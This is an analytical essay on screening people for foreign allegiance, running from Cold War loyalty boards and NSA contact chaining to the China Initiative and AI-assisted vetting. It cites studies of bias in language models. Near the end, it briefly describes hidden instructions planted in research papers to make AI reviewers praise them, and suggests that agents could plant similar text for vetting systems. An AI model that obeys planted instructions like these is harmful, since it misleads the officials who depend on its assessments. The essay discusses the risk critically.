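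Haynes and Klehr's evidence nevertheless supports the strongest defense of the programs. They found that many of the agents belonged to the American Communist Party, so the government had good reason to care about party membership. Suppose that half of the 349 agents belonged to a party of 50,000 people in a country of 140 million. Membership would then have been about 1,400 times as common among the agents as among everyone else, a far higher likelihood ratio than any ancestry criterion could have. Even so, only about one member in 290 would have been an agent. The share was presumably higher among members with access to secrets. That is a reasonable argument for keeping party members out of jobs with such access, but it does not apply to a zoo attendant or to a woman whose brother might join a suspect organization.

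Defenders can also point out that dismissal let the government remove people it could not prosecute. Venona was too secret to use in court, and prosecutors never charged Weisband with espionage. But the government could have dismissed named suspects without checking two million other people. A better argument is that barring Communists deprived Moscow of willing recruits in useful jobs. That may well be true, but the programs' records cannot confirm it, because nobody can count the people Soviet officers would otherwise have recruited.

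Harkness and Harkness defended the broader security standard in *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ* with the case of Joseph Petersen. He was a National Security Agency analyst who had passed a loyalty check under Truman and was later convicted of misusing secret documents, some of which he had shared with the Dutch. His case shows that a test for loyalty to communism could miss a leak to a friendly country, but it is harder to see how asking about memberships or relatives would have caught him.

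In his *Statement by the President on the Government's Employee Loyalty Program*, Truman promised loyal employees that they had nothing to fear from the program. The Truman Library's account quotes a scholarly judgment that the program had a chilling effect on far more people than it dismissed. The historian Clay Risen argues in The Week's *Removing 'the enemy within'* that the Asia experts the State Department fired might have raised the right objections to the Vietnam War. Nobody can test that claim, but the department lost Service and another China specialist, John Carter Vincent, after its own loyalty board had cleared both.

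## Screening by contacts: phone records and research ties

The loyalty boards learned whom an employee knew by sending investigators to question neighbors and colleagues. After the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the U.S. government, obtained telephone companies' call records. These records list which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA could use them to look up the contacts of much of the country's population, both citizens and non-citizens.

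NSA analysts searched the records by contact chaining. An analyst begins with one suspicious number, the "seed," and lists every number that has been in contact with it. The next round adds the contacts of those numbers, and a third adds the contacts of those contacts. The NSA calls each round a hop.

### What three hops reach

If everyone has k contacts, three hops reach at most this many people:

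k + k² + k³

If each person has 75 contacts, three hops reach 75 + 5,625 + 421,875, or 427,575 people, about the population of Minneapolis. Nearly all of them come from the last hop, where the evidence is weakest. Suppose the seed belongs to an agent with nine accomplices, spread over the three hops as follows.

| Hop | People added | Accomplices among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 3 | 1 in 25 |
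| 2 | 5,625 | 4 | about 1 in 1,400 |
| 3 | 421,875 | 2 | about 1 in 211,000 |

Regular calls with a known agent are a good reason to look at someone, but a third-hop link is hardly a reason. Someone added at the third hop here would be half as likely to be an agent as a person picked at random in the earlier example of a million people and ten agents.

The formula gives a maximum because friends tend to know the same people. If two-thirds of each new person's contacts are already on the list, each person after the first hop adds only 25 names, and the total falls to 48,825.

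Busy numbers, by contrast, raise the total. Thousands of people may phone the same pharmacy, clinic or mosque, and anyone who phones the suspect's clinic is two hops from the suspect. Suppose one number in 1,000 belongs to a business with 5,000 contacts and every other number has 75. The average number then has 80 contacts, but a number reached by following a random link has 383 on average, because links lead disproportionately to busy numbers. The surveillance court's orders let NSA technicians remove high-volume numbers from the data. That works for a voicemail service, but a small mosque with 300 callers is harder to distinguish from a person with many contacts.

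Chaining can sort people by ancestry even though phone records don't list it. Suppose the seed is a number in Mogadishu whose user phones a money-transfer office that half the neighborhood also phones. A nurse in Minnesota who calls her mother in that neighborhood is then three hops from the suspect, through her mother and the office. Most of the nurse's colleagues phone nobody in Somalia and are much further away. Distance from a foreign suspect is therefore partly a proxy for where a person's family lives, and closeness is weak evidence against people for whom such links are routine.

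### The warrantless program

In October 2001 President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect phone and internet records in bulk, and to intercept some international communications, without court orders. The surveillance court took over authorizing the program, part by part, between 2004 and 2007. The inspectors general of five agencies later reviewed the program, and the government has declassified much of their report.

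The NSA passed tips from the program to the FBI, which tried in 2006 to measure their usefulness. The FBI called a tip significant if it helped agents identify a terrorist, deport a suspected terrorist or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists. In a sample of tips from October 2001 to December 2005, 1.2 percent were significant. A second study found none in a set of tips from August 2004 to January 2006. If both studies covered the same kind of tip, the significant ones probably came before August 2004.

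One tip in 83 is a poor yield for the agents who had to check the other 82, but high for a search of this kind. If one person in 100,000 is a terrorist, a tip that is right 1.2 percent of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1,200. The analysts started with someone they already suspected, which a sweep by ancestry does not do. The 1.2 percent only approximates the program's precision, because an informant may be innocent and the deported people were only suspects.

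Officials defended the program on other grounds. FBI Director Robert Mueller told the inspectors that he would not dismiss a program because few of its tips led anywhere. He said the bureau had to follow every lead, and nobody had tagged the tips to show what each contributed. Other FBI officials thought of the program as an early warning system. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the program began, said it had helped establish that terrorist cells were not embedded in the country to the extent people feared. That is a real benefit if true, but finding nobody is not very reassuring when the search's detection rate is unknown.

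The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the program had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The CIA had not tracked its own results, so its inspector general could not judge the program's overall usefulness there. Secrecy may have made the program less useful, because the CIA told many senior managers about it but too few of the analysts who might have used it. The analysts who were told found many of the reports vague. Secrecy also weakened the legal review. A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the first assessment, which the department's inspector general found factually flawed.

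### Phone records under court supervision

From May 2006, the surveillance court allowed the NSA to collect phone records in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed after the September 11 attacks. Analysts could start a search only from a phone number that one of 22 designated officials had approved, on reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism. The official could not approve an American's number based solely on activity that the First Amendment protects, but attendance at a particular place of worship could count alongside other evidence.

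The NSA used fewer than 300 seed numbers in 2012, but if each number had 75 contacts, three hops from 300 seeds would reach more than 120 million numbers, before removing overlaps. From late 2012 the court let the NSA run these searches automatically and keep all the results in one database, the "corporate store." Analysts could search the store for a person without reasonable suspicion about them, and the court's orders did not require the NSA to log those searches. The rule limiting where a search could begin therefore did little to protect people whose records were already in the store.

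The NSA also broke the rule about seeds. In January 2009 the government told the court that the agency had been checking the records daily against an alert list. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the standard of suspicion. The court barred the NSA from searching the records without case-by-case permission, except in an emergency, until the agency could restore the judges' confidence.

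The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the program with access to classified material and reported in January 2014. It found no sign of bad faith and attributed the violations to the program's complexity and size. But it could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

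Intelligence agencies had given the board 12 success stories involving the records. In five, the NSA had found no American contacts for a foreign suspect or plot. In most of the others, it had supplied phone numbers that the FBI already had or obtained independently. In the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, for instance, the NSA intercepted an email from Najibullah Zazi to an al-Qaeda courier it was already watching. The NSA later used the phone records to find a number for one of Zazi's accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about.

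Only one case arguably turned up an unknown suspect. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between a Somali number that it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab and a number in San Diego. The FBI traced the second number to Basaaly Moalin, and in 2013 a jury convicted him and three others of sending money to the group, though they had not planned an attack. The FBI had investigated Moalin before, and his number had already come up in other open cases, so the board thought agents might have found him anyway. His number was one of about 2,900 from the program that the NSA sent to other agencies between May 2006 and May 2009.

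In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection had been illegal, but it upheld the four convictions because the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. The judges added that if officials had given the public a different impression of the records' role, that impression did not match the classified file.

The agencies had a reasonable technical argument for the program. With the records in one place, an analyst could trace several hops almost instantly and go back five years. Phone companies had to keep records for only 18 months, and an ordinary request usually revealed only direct contacts. An investigator working one hop at a time might see nothing odd about a suspect's friend and never learn that the friend also phoned a second suspect. The board accepted that investigators could lose some insight this way, but it saw little evidence that the extra speed, history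 or reach had produced results they could not have obtained otherwise.

Officials also said the program could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, who phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000. The board replied that the NSA already knew the safe house's number and could have asked phone companies who had called it. The CIA knew that al-Mihdhar had a U.S. visa but did not put him on a watchlist.

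The program gave no warning of the attempted bombings of a Detroit-bound airliner in 2009 or of Times Square in 2010. Some officials compared it to fire insurance, which they considered worth having even if it was never needed. Two of the board's five members dissented from its recommendation to end bulk collection.

Congress replaced the program in 2015. Under the new version, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request contacts only up to two hops from an approved target. Even so, the agency received records involving more than 19 million phone numbers in 2018, from only 11 targets. The NSA shut the program down in early 2019 after phone companies repeatedly sent it records it had no right to receive. The board reported in 2020 that this version had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two of the reports gave the FBI information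 it did not already have. The FBI looked into one and took no further action, and it opened an investigation based on the other.

The NSA's search method required it to see the contacts of huge numbers of innocent people. Cryptographers have since proposed methods of tracing chains of contacts while revealing much less.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat the theft of American technology for China's benefit. Prosecutors pursued hackers and corporate thieves, but also university researchers who had left Chinese jobs, grants or honorary posts off American forms. Such an omission is conduct, but investigators looked for it mainly among people with ties to China, so those contacts largely determined whose forms they examined. AI checks on grant applicants now search for similar ties.

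The department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so reporters at MIT Technology Review built their own database, starting with the press releases on the department's web page and adding court records and interviews. They counted 148 individual defendants, 88 percent of Chinese ancestry. By late 2021, about a quarter had been convicted.

The department disputed which cases belonged on the list. After the reporters sent it questions, it removed 39 defendants from its web page, including some whose cases had failed. If none of the 39 had been convicted, removing them would have raised the program's apparent conviction rate from a quarter to about a third.

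The other three-quarters included hackers and officials in China who would probably never stand trial in the United States, and defendants still waiting for a verdict, so not all of them were false positives. The defendants also included real agents. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer and Chinese citizen, of trying to steal aviation secrets. Belgian police had arrested him seven months before the initiative began, after an investigation that targeted him individually.

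The defendants were also a small part of the group under suspicion. In July 2020, FBI Director Christopher Wray said nearly half of the bureau's almost 5,000 active counterintelligence cases concerned China. Most of those investigations never became public, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the FBI investigated people who had done nothing wrong.

### Gang Chen and Anming Hu

The engineer Gang Chen, a naturalized American citizen at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was among the best-known defendants. Prosecutors accused him of concealing his ties to China in research grant applications. *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) lists the charges as wire fraud, lying to a federal agent and failing to report a foreign bank account. Chen said that "in the end, you're treated like a spy," though none of the charges was espionage.

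Energy Department officials told prosecutors that Chen had no duty to disclose the affiliations in question on the form, and that the department would have given him the grant even if he had. Prosecutors could have asked the department about this before charging him. At their request, the court dropped the charges on January 20, 2022, a year after his arrest.

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was born in China and was a Canadian citizen, not an American one. In February 2020 federal agents arrested him for allegedly hiding a position at a Beijing university from NASA, which the law bars from funding joint work with Chinese institutions. At Hu's trial, the lead FBI agent admitted that he had falsely told the university that Hu worked with the Chinese military and had used false information to put Hu on the no-fly list. Agents had followed Hu and his son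 for nearly two years without finding evidence of spying.

The jury could not agree on a verdict. In September 2021 the judge acquitted Hu on every count, holding that the government had not shown that he intended to defraud NASA. By then, Hu had lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest. The university later gave him his job back.

In both cases, prosecutors treated an undisclosed tie as a sign of divided allegiance. Forgetful or badly advised researchers also leave ties off forms, and in Chen's case the form did not require the information. Nobody had measured whether such omissions were more common among agents than among other researchers with equally complicated careers.

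The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its National Security Division, said he had found no sign that bias had driven any decision. But he accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to that country.

### Counting defendants by surname

The lawyer Andrew Kim tested for a lower standard using prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, a 1996 law against stealing trade secrets. Court databases do not generally record race, so Kim sorted defendants by name into Chinese, other Asian, Western (including Latino and Eastern European) and Arabic groups. In *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018), he reported that people with Chinese names made up 17 percent of defendants from 1997 to 2009 and 52 percent afterwards. The share with other Asian names stayed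 at 9 percent.

The increase came well before the China Initiative. According to the South China Morning Post, a later version of the study found that the share was already above half under President Obama and stayed there under President Trump. SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* summarizes a version of the study that covered 253 cases and 384 individual defendants from 1996 to 2021. Researchers added cases from prosecutors' press releases to those in the court database and checked names against case documents and news coverage.

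Conviction rates are better evidence of profiling than the rising share of Chinese defendants, which may also reflect an increase in theft for China's benefit. If prosecutors charged people of Chinese heritage on weaker evidence than they required for others, those cases should end in conviction less often. Kim's 2021 study, as reported by MIT Technology Review, found that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged under the act and significantly less likely to be convicted.

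Other explanations are possible. A defendant who has gone back to China may never face trial, and prosecutors sometimes drop a sound case to avoid revealing secrets in court. Comparing averages can also mislead, because if one group includes more people caught in the act, its conviction rate will be higher even when prosecutors apply the same standard to everyone.

Surnames are also a crude measure. "Lee" may be Chinese, Korean or English, and a surname does not show whether someone is an American citizen or a visiting student. Such mistakes would tend to make the groups look more alike, so they probably do not explain the gap. The Committee of 100, which published the 2021 study, is an association of prominent Chinese Americans and had a stake in the result, but anyone can check the court records.

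Prosecutors alleged theft for China's benefit against slightly fewer than half of the defendants in Kim's 2021 data. The Justice Department had said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct benefiting China. Both figures can be right, because the department's appears to cover only thefts meant to help a foreign state, while Kim counted everyone charged under the Economic Espionage Act, including employees who took secrets to an American competitor.

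### Scientists who left

The government investigated many more scientists than it prosecuted. In 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, began asking universities about researchers' undisclosed foreign ties. By 2023 it had raised concerns about 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and 103 had lost their jobs, according to the journal Science. The NIH considered many of the violations serious, and some of the researchers had hidden foreign grants. But very few faced criminal charges, so most never got to contest the accusations at trial as Hu did.

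Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for a 2023 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages could be too high for Chinese American scientists as a whole.

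The researchers also tracked departures through the addresses scientists listed on their publications. After 2018, more scientists of Chinese descent left American institutions each year, and a growing share of them moved to China. The pandemic, visa restrictions and better-funded Chinese universities must account for some of these changes, but the program meant to keep American research from reaching China may also have led some researchers to move there.

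Ruixue Jia and colleagues found that after the NIH investigations began, American life scientists who had collaborated with people in China became less productive relative to those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. The comparison helps rule out causes that affected all international research, such as closed borders, but the pandemic may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

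Some members of Congress still want the China Initiative back. In September 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to re-create it under another name, but the Senate did not act on it. In 2025, while working on the Justice Department's 2026 budget, House appropriators directed the department to restore the program.

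## What AI changes, and the errors measured so far

After the China Initiative, American agencies kept looking for researchers' undisclosed foreign ties, with more help from software. In 2022 the National Science Foundation planned to search several large databases for scientists who had left such ties off their grant applications, according to the University of Illinois' *NSF Hopes Big Data Will Finger Grantees Not Reporting Foreign Support* (2022). Language models can now read documents as well as search them.

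A modern vetting system combines records from many sources, matches them to individuals, scores or summarizes each person, and ranks them for an official. An error at one step carries into the next, where it is harder to see.

### Matching records to people

A researcher's file might combine grant forms, publications, patents, company registers and news stories. Many of these records are out of date. A Chinese laboratory's website may still list someone who left ten years ago, and software that copies the entry records the old job as current. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Sternstein that investigators in the China Initiative mistook past ties for active ones, and that AI systems trained on affiliation and citation records can make the same mistake.

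Matching is fairly simple where every record carries the same identity number. Otherwise software has to compare names, birth dates and employers, and transliterated names cause it to split one person into several or merge several into one. The German police search of 2001 treated different spellings of one man's name as different men. Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet cause the opposite error, because the spelling drops the characters and tones that tell names apart. Several given names, some male and some female, become "Wei," and Zhang is one of the world's most common surnames. A scientist called Wei Zhang can therefore be wrongly credited with a stranger's military-funded papers.

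Even very accurate matching software makes many false links between large lists. Comparing a million people with a list of 10,000 suspects takes 10 billion comparisons. If the software wrongly links only one pair in a million, it produces about 10,000 false links, most of them involving people with common names.

Xapien, a company that sells background-research software, says its product can produce a report in minutes from only a name and can tell apart people who share that name. This is plausible up to a point, since a language model can use clues that older matching rules ignored, such as a person's field and career dates. But it is a vendor's claim, and a buyer would need to know the error rate for people with common names, such as Wei Zhang.

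### Reading and scoring a file

Software also has to work out what a document means. In September 2025 the Republican-led House Select Committee on China published a report, made partly with AI tools, alleging that the Pentagon had subsidized 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. Sternstein describes two of its mistakes. The report credited a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan with sponsoring a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money. It also listed a paper as Pentagon-funded that had an author affiliated with the Chinese military and only referred to work the U.S. military had funded.

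Two mistakes in 1,400 papers do not establish an error rate. The committee declined to discuss them, so it is unclear whether software or staff made them. Smith pointed out that human investigators had made the same kinds of mistake, such as reading joint authorship as direct contact or shared access to data, though two people on a long author list may never have met.

Mistranslation can do more immediate harm. The newspaper Haaretz reported that in October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker, who was not an Israeli citizen, because Facebook's software had translated his caption "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them." No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, and the police released him within hours. Today's models translate far better, but an official who cannot read the original still cannot notice the remaining errors.

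A summary can also omit the uncertainty in its source. If a file lists an unpaid post that a researcher may have held at a Chinese university in 2014, and the summary lists only "a post at a Chinese university," the official reading the summary has no reason to check the file.

### Ranking people, and deferring to the machine

A ranked list always has somebody at the top, even if the population contains no foreign agents. The ranking can also depend on the order in which people are presented to the model. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado had 22 language models choose between pairs of job candidates. The models picked the candidate listed first in the prompt about 64 percent of the time.

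Governments usually answer such worries by promising that a person will make the final decision, which helps only if that person is willing to disagree with the AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates and varied the racial preferences of a simulated AI that advised them. Without advice or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one race, participants favored it too, in up to 90 percent of cases.

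The participants were not security officers, who have more training but also a stronger reason to go along with a flag. An officer who clears a flagged person by mistake may let in a spy, but will probably never find out about rejecting an innocent person. American clearance guidelines reinforce this incentive by requiring officers to resolve doubts in favor of national security.

### The Xinjiang platform

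The best-documented system of this kind is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang use to choose whom to investigate. Nearly everyone it covers is a Chinese citizen. The platform checks for foreign ties, among other things, but it is not purely a screen for foreign allegiance, since China says its aim is to fight terrorism, separatism and extremism.

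In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and a German security company reverse-engineered it. Its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes the findings. The app prompts officials to record a person's blood type, height, bank account, religious status and activities abroad. It marks 36 types of person for special attention and classes 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs for getting around censorship. It sends officers to investigate people who have stayed abroad "for too long," and relatives of people who have foreign links or a new phone number. Using too much electricity can also start an investigation.

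Most of these criteria do not mention religion or ethnicity, and the platform appears to collect data on everyone in the region. Yet it was Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims who were detained en masse. The neutral criteria did not protect them, because officials decided what to do about each flag.

A leaked bulletin from June 2017, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017), concerns people from Xinjiang with papers from abroad. The platform had found 1,535 people who had obtained a foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas, some of whom were no longer Chinese citizens. It had also found 4,341 who had obtained valid documents from Chinese embassies and consulates, as citizens abroad ordinarily do. The command ordered officials to check them one by one. If someone was in the country and suspected terrorism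 "cannot be ruled out," officials were to deport them if they had given up Chinese citizenship and otherwise send them to "concentrated education and training," meaning a camp. Few people can meet such a standard, because it requires them to prove their innocence.

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) gives the results for June 19 to 25 in four prefectures in southern Xinjiang.

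| What happened | People |
|---|---|
| Flagged as suspicious | 24,412 |
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 |
| Criminally detained | 706 |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 |
| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 |

The figures contain mistakes. The four outcomes add up to 419 fewer people than the total, and the prefectures' counts of flagged people add up to 200 more than it. Still, about two-thirds of the people flagged lost their liberty. Only 3 percent went into criminal detention, so even the authorities did not treat most of them as criminal suspects.

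The penalty also depended heavily on where a person lived. In Hotan, officials sent 75 percent of flagged people to camps, compared with 28 percent in Kizilsu. Officials in Hotan criminally detained about one in six, while Kashgar, which had two-thirds of all the flags, reported no criminal detentions. Differences among the people flagged in each place are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Officials who followed up the flags reported many problems with record matching. Some people had moved away, some phones were registered under false names, and some people were using other people's documents, including those of the dead. The command still trusted the platform as much as before. It called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and ordered a search for them, including those who had died or did not seem to exist.

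*The Karakax List* analyzes another leaked document, which covers 311 people from one county who had spent time in the camps. All of them had a relative who had gone abroad and not returned. The document does not show how often having such a relative led to detention, because it includes only people who had one.

The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news," according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which published the bulletins. But the bulletins fit closely with the instructions to officials in the app, which Human Rights Watch obtained separately.

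Much of the platform seems simple. Under one rule, officers must investigate if the person driving a car is not its registered owner. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system and does not know how much it uses more advanced methods. Either way, the mass detentions required linked records, a long list of facts treated as suspicious, and officials under orders to detain people, but not sophisticated AI.

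### What is known about American tools

The Pentagon's plan to vet the academics it funds, who include citizens and non-citizens, is the largest American project described in any detail. Under a January 2026 directive, Sternstein reports, its Chief Digital and AI Office was to find tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring" and create a common database of research grants. The directive also required a year-long damage assessment of selected research, including cases that the House committee had flagged partly with AI. An AI error in the committee's work could therefore lead to a second inquiry by the Pentagon.

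Good data may be scarce. The Pentagon's inspector general sampled Air Force funding transactions and found that about 80 percent lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships. Without those documents, screening software would have to rely more on public information such as joint papers, which is weaker evidence. The Pentagon says its standard practice is not to disclose the criteria or weights in its threat assessments.

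The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined five agencies that fund research, including the Pentagon. Its report *Research Security* (2026) found that none had tested whether their safeguards prevent discrimination. Only the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had data that could help answer the question. Of 657 allegations of improper foreign influence at NIH between 2017 and 2024, 570 concerned China, and most of the accused researchers identified as Asian. But the share of cases that ended in a finding of a serious violation did not differ significantly by race.

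That is some evidence against bias, by the same reasoning as Kim's comparison of conviction rates. The evidence is limited because the NIH both reviewed the accusations and decided how serious they were. A serious violation could be an undisclosed grant rather than spying. The figures also cover the whole review process, so they can't show the effect of any software on its own.

The most recent totals come from GAO's *Small Business Research Programs*, published in November 2026. Five agencies checked more than 28,000 research proposals from small businesses over two years, using analytical tools or counterintelligence reviews. They identified over 1,700 "possible" foreign risks, or about 6 for every 100 proposals. One example was a researcher who was then a professor in China.

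Less is known about the Transportation Department. According to Graham, its AI-assisted checks cover people and organizations that apply for research grants. GAO's study of discrimination did not include the department.

The State Department's "Catch and Revoke" program covers only non-citizens. In March 2025 officials said they would use AI to scan social media for foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other terrorist groups, and would revoke their visas. Freedom House reports that within about three months of President Trump's January order on stricter vetting, the government had changed or revoked the immigration status of more than 1,500 students, and that it later restored many of them after court challenges.

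Those reversals do not measure the AI's accuracy, because much of the total probably came from ordinary record matching. Homeland Security officials told a federal court in April 2025 that staff had run the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a criminal-records database and got about 6,400 hits. Some of the matched students had only faced a charge that prosecutors later dropped. *Wyden, Markey Demand Answers from Trump Administration Using AI and Other Technology*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, describes AI scanning of the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders and a request by members of Congress for GAO to investigate. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to review a sample of the posts the software flagged and a sample of those it did not.

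The Pentagon has also explored using AI in the polygraph tests it gives to people who hold or want security clearances. As of July 2026, it was preparing tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to Sternstein. When she asked about criticisms of this idea, the agency responsible said its current research included no generative AI, large language models, or analysis of voices or facial expressions, but that it would keep monitoring those technologies. It did not address other models that researchers had been developing to find "deceptive speech" patterns in spoken and written language.

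### The case for automation

Supporters argue that people cannot do this work by hand. If the Pentagon's two overseers each worked 2,000 hours a year and reviewed all 27,000 awards, they would have about nine minutes per award. If software flagged 6 percent of the awards, as in the small-business programs, they could spend almost two and a half hours on each flag. David Cattler, a former head of the Pentagon's vetting agency, told Sternstein that automation picks out what matters from a large volume of often duplicate alerts. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst, sees a narrower role for it in tedious jobs such as comparing disclosure forms with blacklists. He thinks the Pentagon still needs more people who know the languages and the rules.

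Supporters also see AI as a better option than blanket bans on foreign researchers. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's Research Labs Are Wide Open to Espionage* opposes such bans and proposes quick clearance for low-risk people, with human review of anyone the software flags. Assessing individuals would be fairer than banning people by nationality, but the article gives no error rate for any of its proposed tools. One of them is voice analysis, which the Pentagon's vetting agency now says is not part of its polygraph research.

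The volume of cases is a good reason to give officials some help, but it is not evidence that the help is accurate. In the example above, the overseers have more time for the flagged awards because they never look at the other 94 percent, so any agent the software misses would get through.

### Names, nationality and dialect

Researchers have tested whether language models judge the same material differently depending on who seems to have produced it. *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), by Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale, reports the experiment closest to allegiance screening. They collected 192,000 ratings from four models of how far each agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics. When the text had no named source, the models' ratings were mostly similar. When the researchers attributed the same text to a Chinese person,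 all four models rated their agreement with it lower, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On Taiwan's sovereignty, the DeepSeek model's agreement fell by as much as 75 percent.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) tested language models on résumés that were identical except for the names. With simple instructions, the models showed little bias. Adding realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, made interview rates differ by up to 12 percent. The models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, so one can't assume in advance which group a model will favor. Altering how the models represented race and gender internally cut the gap to less than 2.5 percent.

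Dialect can affect a model's judgments even when nobody mentions race. In a *Nature* study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked models to judge defendants from a short statement in either African American English or standard American English. The models convicted about 69 percent of the first group and 62 percent of the second.

None of these experiments asked a model to look for disloyalty, and developers have since replaced most of the models. But they show that a model can show no bias in a simple test and still be biased in realistic use. Small gaps between groups matter more in screening than in hiring, because almost everyone flagged is innocent. Suppose a system flags 1 percent of 100,000 people with English names and 1.5 percent of 100,000 people with Chinese names. Nearly all of the 500 extra people flagged in the second group would be innocent.

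### Nationality in a Dutch risk model

In what became the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model from 2013 to choose benefit claims for closer checks. The model used nationality directly as an input and gave higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch nationals, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Officials who reviewed the high-risk claims were not told why the model had chosen them, which made it difficult to disagree with its choices.

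The authority also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, about 1.4 million of them in 2018, when it should have deleted them years earlier. The scandal therefore affected both citizens and non-citizens, though the model used only whether someone was Dutch. The Dutch privacy regulator found both the record-keeping and the model's use of nationality unlawful, and fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021. The authority had wrongly made tens of thousands of parents repay benefits, often because of small mistakes on forms, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model caused only part of this harm, and much of the rest came from harsh repayment rules and fraud investigations aimed at whole groups.

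The model learned from past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and such data can make a group look riskier just because officials suspected it more in the past. For example, two groups of 10,000 people might make mistakes at the same rate, 2 percent. Officials check 1,000 people in the first group and find 20 mistakes, then check 100 in the second and find 2. If the model's builders count everyone unchecked as correct, the first group looks ten times as risky. The model then sends more checks to that group, and the next year's data seem to confirm its prediction.

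A benefits office can break this cycle by checking a random sample of claims against receipts, but random checks would work much less well for loyalty, because there is no comparable record to check it against.

### What is new

Expense limited older screens. Germany's search for sleepers, for example, tied up hundreds of officers. When software can produce a report on anyone in minutes, an agency has less reason to limit whom it screens. But it still has to pay for following up flags, and the people flagged still face the consequences.

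Language models can also use free text as evidence. A model could read every explanation that officials ignored on the 1943 questionnaires. It could also read a lifetime of jokes, arguments and messages to relatives, but nobody has measured how much more common any given remark is among agents than among other people. Text is easy to manipulate, too. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. An agent could try hiding similar instructions in text that a vetting system reads.

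Continuous monitoring, which the Pentagon wants, gives a system many more chances to be wrong. If a monthly check wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people, and each month's result is independent, about 11 percent of them will be flagged at least once in a year and 70 percent in ten years. The true figures would be lower, because most of a person's file stays the same from month to month, which makes the results less independent. There is still good reason to check more than once, since repeated checks could catch an agent whom a foreign service recruited after the first one, and some American spies passed a single background check and kept spying for years.

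Automation may also leave fewer officials in a position to object. The census director who resisted opening individual returns, the general who resisted mass detention in Hawaii and the Energy Department officials in Gang Chen's case each had a job the screening depended on or knew something the people in charge did not. Screening requires fewer such people when software joins the databases and writes the summaries. The officials who remain can also be controlled more closely, as in Xinjiang, where the app scores them on how well they complete their tasks.

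The risk of AI replacing officials who might object should not be exaggerated, because many officials in past programs had the chance to object and went along. The Xinjiang authorities also needed many people to do the work. Human Rights Watch reports that from 2014 they sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch people at home. But a government might want better AI partly so that it can do without such officials.

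### Which errors better models could reduce

| Past error | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|
| German police linked strangers with similar names | Yes, if the records contain enough detail to tell them apart |
| Officials in 1943 ignored explanations of qualified answers | Yes, though someone must still decide what the answers mean |
| The House report mistook a reference for funding | Yes, this is mostly a matter of careful reading |
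| Several agencies relied on the same faulty file | Partly, if the system traces each claim to its source |
| An FBI agent used false information against Anming Hu | No, unless another record contradicts it |
| Loyalty boards suspected people because of their relatives | No, a model can report the tie correctly and the inference is still weak |
| Spies with clean files passed their checks | Only if the evidence is somewhere in the data |

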